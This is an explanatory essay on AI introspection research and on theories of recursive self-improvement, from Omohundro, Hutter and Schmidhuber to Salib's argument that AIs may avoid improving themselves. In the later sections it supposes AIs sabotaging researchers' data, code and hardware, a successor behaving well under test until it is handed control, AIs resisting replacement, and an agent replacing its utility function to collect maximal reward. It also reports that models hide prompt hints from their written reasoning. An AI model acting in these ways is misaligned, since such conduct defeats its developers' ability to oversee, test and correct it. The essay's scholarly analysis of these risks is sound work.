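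He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its processing, added these numbers to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought and identify the concept. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the word, so that it could not infer the answer from its own text.

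Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push toward agreement.

In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model's output denied any detected thought but included the phrase "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections could take over its answers completely or garble them.

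In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it had not. If he had also injected the matching concept into its activations just before that reply, it tended to answer that the word was intentional. The model was apparently using its earlier internal states to judge what it had meant to say.

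Singh and colleagues argued that a model that notices an injection might only be noticing that something is odd. They added trials in which they changed only the prompt, by telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but they also labelled these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

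Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the models lack introspection. A general alarm might be useful to a system that edits itself, since it could reveal that an edit had disturbed something. But it would not show what had changed, which the system would need to know to decide whether to keep the edit.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked for something more specific than an alarm. They gave OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. For each word of that sentence they replaced the activations h with

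h + α · r · v

where v is a direction of length one, r is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. With α at 4, the disturbance was four times as large as the activations themselves. The version of the model that had finished learning to predict text, but had not yet had any training as an assistant, answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent for guessing. When the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer instead, its accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

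A simple classifier trained to find the altered sentence from the model's activations was right 98.3 per cent of the time early in the model's training, when the model itself was still guessing. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier reached 37.2 per cent. The disturbance is very easy to detect in the activations, so a model that reports it correctly may have no wider knowledge of its own computation.

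Other evidence suggests that models can detect more than they usually report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model while it read a passage, removed the concept, and then asked the model whether one had been injected. The model answered yes with a probability of 0.3 per cent. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent, with few additional false alarms.

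Injections are artificial, and models' reports about their ordinary processing may be less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer into a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

### A drive or a by-product of training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) compared versions of one model from successive stages of its training to find out how models acquire the ability to detect injected thoughts. After learning only to predict text, the model claimed to detect injected thoughts whether or not there were any. Training on example answers did not help. The model first detected injected thoughts without false alarms after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair it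 is shown.

The ability to introspect depended on the contrast between better and worse answers in the training data, and the answers did not need to be about introspection. The ability still appeared when Macar and colleagues removed each subject area from the data in turn, and training on any one area alone also produced it to some extent.

They also traced part of the mechanism in another model, Gemma 3 27B. Some features of the network promote the answer "no" by default, and other features that respond to disturbances suppress them. Later training can hide the ability as well as create it. When the researchers disabled the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

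By contrast, OLMo 3 acquired the ability to locate a disturbed sentence while learning to predict text. The two results are compatible because a model that answers yes to every question fails a yes-or-no test but can still do well when it has to choose one sentence out of nine.

The self-knowledge came from training for some other purpose in every case except Binder's experiments, where researchers trained models to predict themselves. Blandfort and Pawar note that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. *Me, Myself, and π*, whose findings are more favourable to introspection, also concludes that the ability emerges from standard training without anyone teaching it.

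Current models' self-knowledge is therefore best explained as a by-product. A system with Omohundro's drive would gather knowledge about itself because it needed it for its goal, and would have good reason to make its self-model accurate. The flattering self-reports fit this prediction poorly, although Blandfort and Pawar could not entirely rule out that models know more about themselves than they reveal.

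These experiments do not refute the drive, because they measured what models could say about themselves when asked, and the answers did not help the models achieve any goal of their own. A direct test would give an agent a task it could do better if it understood itself, and let it decide whether to spend time studying itself. The agent might then read its scaffold, keep records of its mistakes or run trials on a copy of itself without being told to.

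## What the improvements were expected to be

In the Stanford talk, Omohundro pictured a self-improving system as something like an extremely good compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a particular machine. Unlike an ordinary compiler, it would keep working after the program had started to run. According to the talk's abstract, posted on the events website Upcoming (2007), the system would eventually also improve programming languages, the logics for stating problems, the processor's instruction set and the hardware architecture.

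### Writing code from a specification

The expected improvements began with software synthesis, automatic programming that would replace human programmers. Omohundro had become convinced it was needed while helping to develop pSather, a parallel programming language. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined about 30 lines of its code over six months before anyone found a race condition, an error that appears only when parallel processes interleave in an unlucky order. He decided that the system should prove code correct rather than leave people to judge it.

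A proof needs a formal statement of what the code must do. For code that sorts a list of numbers, it could be that the output contains the same numbers as the input and that no number is smaller than the one before it. Omohundro noted that there are many languages for writing such statements, and that first-order logic, with its "for all" and "there exists", can model all of them.

Very many sorting programs satisfy the statement, and the system has to pick the fastest one for its data and its machine. Omohundro called this the harder part, and the part that needs AI, because the system must choose with incomplete knowledge. Human programmers have the same difficulty. An array makes it quick to reach any item and a linked list makes it quick to insert one, but programmers often have to choose long before they know how the program will use the data. A synthesis system could make a provisional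 choice, watch the program run, and rewrite the code if it had guessed wrong.

Many of the possible rewrites trade memory for speed. The shortest program that does the job is at one extreme, and it may have to unpack itself before it can run. A longer program can store answers it needs often instead of recalculating them. The other extreme is a table of all the answers. A table for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 entries, which is manageable, but one for two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion. The best program is usually somewhere in between.

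In the Summit talk, Omohundro predicted that systems would find optimizations too complicated for any human programmer to attempt. His example was keeping data compressed in a computer's main memory and unpacking it only in the small, fast cache. All these changes make a program faster without changing what it computes, so they can be proved correct.

### Dividing a fixed amount of memory

The system must also decide how to divide the memory among its parts. Omohundro derived his resource balance principle from this problem, using two programs that share a fixed amount of space.

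Suppose two routines run one after the other. The first takes 400/s₁ seconds if it has s₁ units of memory, and the second takes 100/s₂ seconds if it has s₂ units. There are 30 units in all, so the system has to minimise

T = 400/s₁ + 100/s₂, where s₁ + s₂ = 30

An equal split of the memory takes 33.3 seconds. At that point, extra memory saves time at a rate of about 1.8 seconds per unit in the first routine (400/s₁²), but only about 0.4 seconds per unit in the second (100/s₂²). The system should therefore move memory to the first routine until the two rates are equal. That happens when s₁ is twice s₂, which gives a split of 20 and 10 and a total of 30 seconds.

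| Memory for first routine | Memory for second routine | Total seconds | Seconds saved per extra unit, first routine | Seconds saved per extra unit, second routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 33.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 12 | 30.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 8 | 30.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 5 | 36.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

With the same memory, the first routine takes four times as long as the other, but it gets only twice as much memory because each additional unit helps it less than the one before. Omohundro compared this balance to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressure on both sides is equal.

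Omohundro then applied the argument to almost everything a system has to divide up, including compilation time, learning time, the precision of each calculation and the effort it puts into proving different theorems. In the Summit talk, he used the human body as an example. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, the body would work better if the heart had some of the lungs' space.

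He treated memories in the same way. A memory is useful only for the better decisions it will lead to, so a system would keep a memory about tigers in full if it might save the system's life. It would compress less important memories, merge others into a general model and forget the rest. He thought languages follow a similar rule. Speakers shorten the phrases for common concepts until they become single words, and words for rarer concepts drop out of use.

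The principle describes the best division of resources but not how to find it. In real software, the system must measure or guess how much each part would gain from a little more of a resource. The principle also relies on each extra unit helping less than the one before. If a routine is useless until its whole data set fits in memory, a system that tries only small shifts of memory will never discover that a large one would be worthwhile.

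Rebalancing also has a limit, which in the example is a saving of 3.3 seconds per run. Doubling the memory to 60 units would cut the time to 16.7 seconds, even with an inefficient equal split. This fits Omohundro's other prediction, that such systems would try to acquire more resources.

### When to stop thinking

Working out how to divide resources also uses resources, and so does working out how long to spend on that. The two routines show why Omohundro expected this regress to end in action. If the program will run only once, the ideal split saves 3.3 seconds compared with running it immediately on an equal split, so all the thinking about the split, at every level, must take less than 3.3 seconds to be worthwhile. If the program will run 10,000 times, the same split saves more than nine hours, so a long search can be worthwhile.

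This shows that endless deliberation would be irrational, but not how a system could determine exactly when to stop. Finding the ideal stopping point would itself take more deliberation, so at some level the system must follow a rule already in place. Two designs from IDSIA, an AI laboratory near Lugano in Switzerland, handled this problem differently. Marcus Hutter's design fixed the shares of time in advance, while Jürgen Schmidhuber's let the machine change them.

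### Hutter's search through all proofs

Omohundro told his Stanford audience about Hutter's result because it gave a theoretical framework for self-improvement, though he said it was not directly practical. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) starts from a program that solves a problem correctly but perhaps slowly, and shows how to build another program that looks for faster methods while working on the answer.

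Hutter's program divides its time between three processes. The first uses 10 per cent to search all proofs in a formal system, in order of length. When it finds a proof that another program always gives the same answers as the original within a stated time limit, it adds that program to a list. The second, also with 10 per cent, calculates the time limits for the given input and notes which listed program has the lowest. The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run the best program found so far. It runs the program for one step, then starts again and runs it for two, then four, then eight, so that it never spends long on a slow program when a faster one has turned up.

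For an input x, and for any program p that qualifies for the list, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · time_t(x) + c

Here t(x) is the proven time limit for p, and time_t(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants d and c depend on p but not on the input. The factor is 5 because restarting with doubled allowances can take up to four times as long as running the program once, and because this process gets only 80 per cent of the time.

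If the limit is quick to calculate, the first term dominates for large enough inputs. Hutter's example was multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known alternative takes a number of steps that grows only as n^2.81. Nobody knew whether there was a method whose steps grew as slowly as n² log n. If such a method and a proof of its speed and correctness exist, Hutter's program will take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables, even though nobody has written the method down.

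Omohundro described Hutter's result as coming within a factor of five of the fastest algorithm for any well-defined problem. This is correct only in Hutter's sense of "well-defined". *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that he means problems whose solutions have formal proofs of correctness and provable time limits that are quick to calculate. Hutter could not simply drop this restriction, because a theorem by Manuel Blum shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm.

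The constant c makes the program useless in practice. It grows with the number of proofs the program may have to go through before reaching the right one, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of proof length. For a proof of L bits, Hutter's estimate is 40 × 2^(L+1), multiplied by a term for checking each proof. If the proof is only 1,000 bits long, about the length of a short sentence, c is more than 10^302 steps. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36.

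Hutter called his bounds on the constants "tremendous". He pointed out that the program has to search for proofs only once for each problem, because it can save its place for the next input, and he hoped that better theorem provers would shrink the constants. He also acknowledged that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

### The Gödel machine

Hutter's program can replace the method it uses to solve a problem, but it cannot improve its own search. The order in which it goes through proofs and how it divides its time never change. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a design with no such fixed part. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

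The machine starts with two pieces of software. The solver deals with the world, for example by playing chess, and the searcher looks for useful changes to any of the software, including itself. The machine also has a set of axioms, the statements its proofs start from. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what software it started with, what its designers know about its environment, and how its utility function counts rewards and costs.

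The searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine, together with attempted proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only when the searcher has proved a statement of this form:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present one)

If the system keeps its present program, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. A proof in favor of a rewrite therefore shows that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. From this, Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The proof must also account for how the rewrite will affect all later rewrites, so a change to the searcher has to pass the same test as a change to the solver.

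The chess machine that expected 74 wins with tuning and 60 without would have to prove that tuning raises its expected wins, but would not need the exact numbers. Schmidhuber thought that modest rewrites would often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, a machine controls an agent that wants to avoid hunger. At 8 p.m. the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The machine may be able to prove quickly that it should change its plans and leave for the supermarket now, and it can work out the best route later.

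The same test covers very different kinds of changes. A Gödel machine could change how much time it gives the searcher, which Hutter had fixed in advance. If it knew it would last 100 years, it might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If it could earn the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it might delete the searcher and most of its other software, like the sea squirt in Bostrom's example, which digests part of its brain.

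Schmidhuber's Gödel machine adopts a change to itself only if it can prove that the change will help. Any formal system rich enough for arithmetic is either inconsistent or contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must ignore some changes that would help it. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, since humans cannot prove such things either. But humans often adopt a change without proof because it worked when they tried it, and the machine's rule forbids this.

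The Gödel machine also faced more practical obstacles. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, noted that nobody had yet built one. Someone would first have to write a solver and a utility function general enough for non-trivial tasks. Without very powerful axioms, which demand great foresight from the programmer, the search for proofs would probably take too long to be feasible. Each proof would have to show that all later rewrites would also be beneficial, which Nivel and colleagues called extremely hard.

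Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was trying to build a Gödel machine with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he described Sleight, a programming system he had written in which running code can inspect and change itself. On an ordinary desktop computer, the code had about 50 million opportunities per second to begin doing so. Software could therefore already read and alter itself, and the difficulty was proving things about it. Theorem provers are usually designed to reason about things that do not change, but a Gödel machine has to reason about running code, including its own prover. Steunebrink also mentioned a possible obstacle from Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

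AI systems now prove theorems far beyond the reach of the provers of 2013, so finding proofs may no longer be the main difficulty. But a proof about the real world is reliable only if its axioms are accurate. Schmidhuber had answered this objection by adding the axioms of probability theory, so that the machine could prove statements about expected rewards. This handles uncertainty only within the environments the axioms allow for. If the axioms misdescribe the chess machine's opponents, the machine may validly prove from them that a change will win more games, yet lose more games after making it.

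### Redesigning the hardware

Omohundro thought the same reasoning would lead a system to redesign its hardware. In the simplest case it would decide how many memory cards to plug in or how many computers to connect. With better technology it would design chips, and ultimately place individual atoms.

Omohundro expected energy to be the main constraint. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A calculation that erases nothing has no such minimum. A reversible computer comes close to this by keeping enough information to undo each step. It runs the calculation forward, copies out the answer, which still uses some energy, and then runs backward to restore its memory. Omohundro argued that a machine that knew the position of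 every atom could also build objects with very little waste, by forming each chemical bond slowly and recovering the energy, much as an electric car does when it brakes.

Omohundro based his account of the possible results on designs by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. One was a mechanical computer 400 nanometres across that would perform a billion operations a second on 60 billionths of a watt. A kilowatt would run ten billion of them, packed into about a cubic millimetre, and Omohundro said they would have more computing power than all the computers then in existence. A one-kilogram factory would produce these machines, and copies of itself, for about a dollar a kilogram. Drexler, who was in the audience, objected that Omohundro overstated what the factory could do, since it could make only a limited class of things, and "certainly not reversibly".

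Omohundro mentioned a forecast of ten to fifteen years for this kind of manufacturing. Drexler said a few decades, and someone remarked that it had been ten or fifteen years away for a long time. Self-Aware Systems' 2010 slides, *Complexity Virtualization and the Future of Cooperation*, still list slow, energy-saving physical changes and atomically precise designs among the pressures on a single system. The forecast's fifteen years ended in 2022 without such a factory. Omohundro's general argument for self-improvement does not depend on this kind of manufacturing, because a system could also benefit from a better conventional chip.

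### What the picture assumed

Omohundro, Hutter and Schmidhuber all assumed that a system could understand what it was changing. The programming language and the hardware determine what a line of code does, so a system can reason about what a different line would do. This is true of the scaffold of a modern AI agent but not of the weights of its model.

They also assumed that a proof could show whether a change was an improvement. That works for a sorting program, which can be judged by its speed. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that a change to general-purpose software may improve it in one area and make it worse in another, so it is hard to tell whether the new version is better overall. In principle, a utility function solves this by weighing gains against losses. But the system would still have to predict how the change would affect everything it might do, and nobody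 knows how to prove such a prediction for a general system.

The alternative is to judge changes by experience, as Nivel and colleagues did. Their system adds very small pieces of code to itself and removes those that perform badly. A new piece starts with a low reliability score, so it has little influence until it has predicted events correctly. After watching people hold interviews about recycling for about 20 hours, a prototype could act as interviewer or interviewee without making a mistake, using a vocabulary of 100 words. The method does not guarantee that a change is the best possible, and it can fail if the system gets too little or misleading information from its environment. But it produced a working system, and the programs that now edit their own code also rely mostly on tests instead of proofs.

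Another assumption was that an AI would redesign itself. AI developers today usually train a new model, often with help from an existing one whose weights don't change. An AI that helps build a better model is not necessarily improving itself or acting on a drive to do so.

The largest omission was learning from huge data sets. Omohundro's design used machine learning only to make estimates that would help the system perform a task someone had already specified. Language models learn to translate or write essays by training on enormous amounts of text, and nobody has a formal specification of a good essay from which a system could derive a program. Much of the progress in AI since 2007 has come from training larger networks on more data with more computing power, which requires no such specification.

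Omohundro said that if nanotechnology arrived before AI, extremely powerful computers would make "fairly brute force approaches" to AI possible. His example was scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating it.

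## The risk a system runs by changing itself

A system that might damage its goals by editing itself has a reason to study itself first, and perhaps a reason not to make the edit. Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. Judged by its original goal, the changed agent is worse than one that was never changed.

The earlier break-even calculation for the chess program ignored this danger. Suppose that study has a chance e of ruining the program's goal, and that a ruined program wins no more games. Study then pays only when

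(1 − e)(T − c)q > Tp

In the earlier example, skipping 100 games to study raised the program's share of wins from 50 to 60 per cent. With 10,000 games left, it should study only if e is below about 16 per cent.

| Games left | Wins without study | Wins if study goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 540 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,940 | 15.8% |
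| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 599,940 | 16.7% |

Without this danger, even a small gain was worthwhile to a program that counts all its wins equally, if its future was long enough. With it, the acceptable risk never exceeds 1 − p/q, here one in six, however long the future, because a ruined goal spoils the extra games too. This limit falls as the program gets better. Going from 60 to 65 per cent justifies a risk of at most 8 per cent, and going from 95 to 96 per cent justifies about 1 per cent. Small risks also add up, so after ten changes that each carry a 5 per cent risk, the chance that the original goal has survived is only about 60 per cent.

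The risk a system can accept depends largely on how bad the damage would be. If the faulty edit makes the program prefer long games, but it still wins 40 per cent of them, it can accept a risk of up to 47 per cent with 10,000 games left. The book lover can accept much less risk, because a faulty edit would make it destroy what it used to value.

### A stronger successor as a rival

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave a reason to think that the risk is large in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He started from the usual argument that a very capable AI would threaten people. That argument has three premises. A system of any ability can have any goal. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. And it is hard to give a system exactly the goal its maker intends (the alignment problem). None of these premises depends on the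 maker being human, so Salib applied the argument to an AI as the maker.

He adapted Bostrom's well-known story about an AI that runs a paper clip factory. The AI builds a stronger system and tells it to collect steel. The new system starts to dismantle the computers the first one runs on. When the first AI tries to switch it off, the new system destroys its creator, because it can't collect steel if it is off.

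The first AI could instead pass on its own goal. But if that goal counts only the paper clips a system makes itself, a successor with the same goal would compete with the first AI for metal. Salib thinks such goals are the likely default, because rewarding a system for every paper clip anybody makes would teach it very little.

The problem remains even if there is a single shared measure of success, or if a system retrains itself instead of building another. Training can leave a system with a goal that only correlated with reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When researchers then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

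In the same way, the factory AI might have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. Its successor, trained on the same measure, might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard them as a waste of metal it could have bent. The first AI also couldn't just pass on its goal of bending metal, because training spreads a learned goal over billions of weights that the AI can't interpret.

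The argument applies only to a system that judges the future by its present goal and can foresee that its successor's goal may differ. Salib says that "fear" is only a metaphor and that his argument does not depend on AIs having feelings.

### Which ability comes first

Salib argued that a system's behaviour depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: improving itself, seeing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. A system without the first ability can't choose to improve itself, one without the second won't hesitate to do so, and one with the third has no reason to fear its successors. He gave each of the six possible orders a provisional level of danger to humanity.

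| Order of emergence | What the system does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Starts improving, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
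| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considered the third order by far the most likely, because he expected easier abilities to emerge first. To see the risk, a system must know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it must also be able to do machine learning research beyond the state of the art. Aligning a successor is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a strong system than to build one with the right goal. He added that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the field, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine learning research.

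He predicted that AI progress would therefore level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had any say. That qualification makes the prediction hard to test, because people can keep improving models even if every AI would prefer to stop. Only evidence about what AIs do when the choice is theirs can support or refute it. A model's ability to explain the danger when asked is weak evidence, because the model may not act on the explanation.

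Salib also argued that the dangerous orders would be less alarming if they turned out to be likely. Alignment would usually come before self-improvement only if it were easier, and since people can already improve AI, they should then be able to solve alignment soon. This assumes that alignment is about as hard for people as it is for AIs.

### Gans's economic model

The economist Gans (2017) had reached a related conclusion several years earlier in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He analysed a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can take everything that weaker agents own. His paper clip AI starts with no power but can spend resources to get some. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining power until it owns everything.

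Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on an AI whose goal is to gain power. That AI would take the paper clip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paper clip AI foresees that it would then make no clips, so it never switches the other AI on.

The AI does switch on research specialists, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. These specialists won't create a power specialist either, since they would lose their own resources to it. Gans's conclusion is therefore narrower than Salib's. The AI keeps getting better at making paper clips, but it has to trade for its metal.

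Salib thought Gans's model relied on two strong assumptions, and cited a 2017 review of AI safety papers that found both debatable. One is that an AI can improve only by creating separate specialists. Gans acknowledged that he could not determine in his paper whether an AI might instead rewrite itself and keep its original goal. If it could, his model again predicts that the AI takes everything.

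The other disputed assumption is that the AI can't align its specialist. Gans considered a specialist whose goal is to gain power, hand over the proceeds and then stop. He argued that the specialist could never be quite sure its help was no longer needed. Since switching itself off would be irreversible, it would stay on and might keep gathering power with resources the paper clip AI wanted for clips.

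Gans's proof assumes that the loss of control is certain, and the result changes if it is only very likely. Suppose the AI can make 10 tonnes of clips by trading, but 1,000 tonnes if an obedient specialist seizes the world's metal. A 2 per cent chance of obedience gives an expected 20 tonnes, so an AI that maximises expected clips would take the risk. In the chess program's formula, a hundredfold gain raises the acceptable risk to 99 per cent. Salib's argument has the same weakness. It is strongest for modest gains, or for goals that the system can nearly achieve already.

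### Changes that leave the goal alone

When Salib posted his argument on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, readers pointed out that a system can improve in some ways without endangering its goals. Faster processors and better tools leave the weights unchanged. A rewrite that provably gives the same outputs in less time, as Omohundro had in mind for a self-improving compiler, also preserves the goal.

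Replying there as petersalib, he agreed that some changes carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform a system's abilities. He said his argument concerned "improvements that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in the model's goals". This restriction makes the argument more plausible but much weaker, because it no longer shows that AIs will not want to improve themselves, only that they will avoid or delay the kinds of improvement that threaten their goals. How much they could gain from other improvements is an empirical question.

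Salib argued that even switching to faster hardware carries some risk for an AI. To get the hardware, it might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. He also suggested that a simulated human brain running at very high speed would become a very different person, because the world around it would seem to move so slowly. Both problems are smaller for an AI that rents twice as many ordinary processors.

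Readers also objected that building a stronger rival is not the same as improving oneself, but the distinction matters less than it seems. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, pointed out that if a system replaces most of its code over several generations, it is hard to say what "self" refers to. He suggested thinking of the process as creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Salib, too, was concerned only with whether the system that acts afterwards shares the original goal.

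A system might also try a change, check the result and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that a successor with new goals would want to keep them and would refuse to go back. This is a good objection to a system that overwrites itself before checking, but it is less convincing if the old version keeps running and tests the new one as a copy that it can delete.

Suppose a course of study has a 30 per cent chance of ruining the chess program. With 10,000 games left, the program would win about 4,160 on average if it studied, against 5,000 if it did nothing. Now suppose it can train a copy instead, then use the time of another 100 games on a test that catches nine out of ten ruined copies and never rejects a sound one. That leaves 9,800 games. There is a 70 per cent chance that the copy is sound and wins 60 per cent of them, and a 27 per cent chance that the copy fails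 the test and the original program carries on as before. The average is now about 5,440 wins, so the change is worth making.

The test has to be reliable, though. A successor that detected it was being tested might behave well until the old version handed over control. Human developers face the same problem with their models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey, also cites evidence that automated measures of success can become invalid when they evolve together with the system they measure.

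### Copying a goal and racing against rivals

An AI may also find alignment easier than people do. People can't write down everything they value, but an AI's goal might be as simple as winning chess games. Salib's objection that learned goals are buried in the weights applies to today's neural networks, but perhaps not to the systems those networks might design. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, suggests that an AI trained like today's might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. The page's general view, contrary to Salib's, is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

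If simple goals are easier to pass on, Salib's reassurance about the dangerous orders fails. An AI might learn to build successors that care only about chess long before anyone learns to build an AI that cares about human welfare. The systems with the simplest goals would then have the least reason to hold back from improving themselves, and those goals might be the furthest from what people want.

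Competition could also push a system into a change it would otherwise avoid. With 10,000 games left and no way to test, the chess program rejects a 30 per cent risk of ruin because 4,160 expected wins are fewer than 5,000. But suppose a stronger rival has a one in four chance of replacing the program before it plays again if it stays as it is. It then expects only 3,750 wins from doing nothing. If the improved version would be safe from the rival, the program should take the risk.

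Salib saw this problem, and suspected that similar races explain why people keep building stronger AI despite knowing the danger. But he suggested that AIs might find it easier than people do to agree to hold back. They could show each other their code to prove their intentions, and identical copies could predict one another's choices. There might also be very few AIs at first, and a single AI would not need to coordinate with others.

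People would still be building new systems, though, and Salib thought AIs might try to prevent this too, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. The AIs would have an extra reason to do so, because developers tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive.

That reason can also favour going ahead. A system that can't stop its developers from replacing it may find that building an imperfect successor is the best remaining way to achieve its goal. An agreement among AIs is fragile, because one capable system that is careless or mistaken about the risk can break it. Human behaviour also counts against Salib's argument, since groups of people can understand a danger and still go ahead.

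### Why a system can't simply prove its successor safe

A cautious system might accept only successors that it can prove trustworthy, much as the Gödel machine requires a proof before it rewrites itself. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this difficult.

Imagine that the chess machine makes a risky move only after proving that the move is sound. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. It can't check all the successor's moves in advance, because that would mean doing the successor's thinking itself. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. For any statement X, such as "this queen sacrifice wins", it would have to prove

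if there is a proof of X, then X is true

Löb's theorem states that a logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove the sentence "if X is provable in this logic, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. If the machine could prove this sentence for every X, it could therefore prove every X, including that a losing chess sacrifice wins, and its logic would be worthless. So the machine can prove that a successor using the same logic would be right about X only if it can prove X itself.

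The difficulty would remain even if the successor were an exact copy with the same goals. The mathematician Nik Weaver noted in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine considering a rewrite can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

One workaround is to give the successor a weaker logic. The machine can start with an extra axiom stating that everything the weaker logic proves is true, and can then approve a successor that uses only that logic. But that successor can approve only a system with a still weaker logic. If the machine starts with five such axioms, one for each weaker logic, the fifth successor can't approve a successor of its own.

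In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They studied "tiling agents", each of which builds a successor of the same general kind, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to Weaver, they found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and all have at least a fixed minimum of deductive power. These constructions are mathematical objects, not working software.

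Later work found that the problem extends beyond arithmetic. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use a standard set of logics to describe what agents know and believe. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents (2024)* shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem and still give a reasonable account of knowledge and belief.

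The obstacle constrains only a system that requires proof. Bill Hibbard argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both rest on assumed probabilities. A system that relies on statistics can estimate e and accept a small risk, but it has no guarantee.

### Agents that would accept a harmful change

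Salib, like Omohundro before him, assumed that a system would want to protect its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether it would depends on how it evaluates its future. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the utility function, or the whole decision rule, that the agent will use at the next step.

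Everitt and colleagues give the example of an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three types of agent. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future situation with the utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future behaviour as if it had not changed itself. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the change will affect its behaviour.

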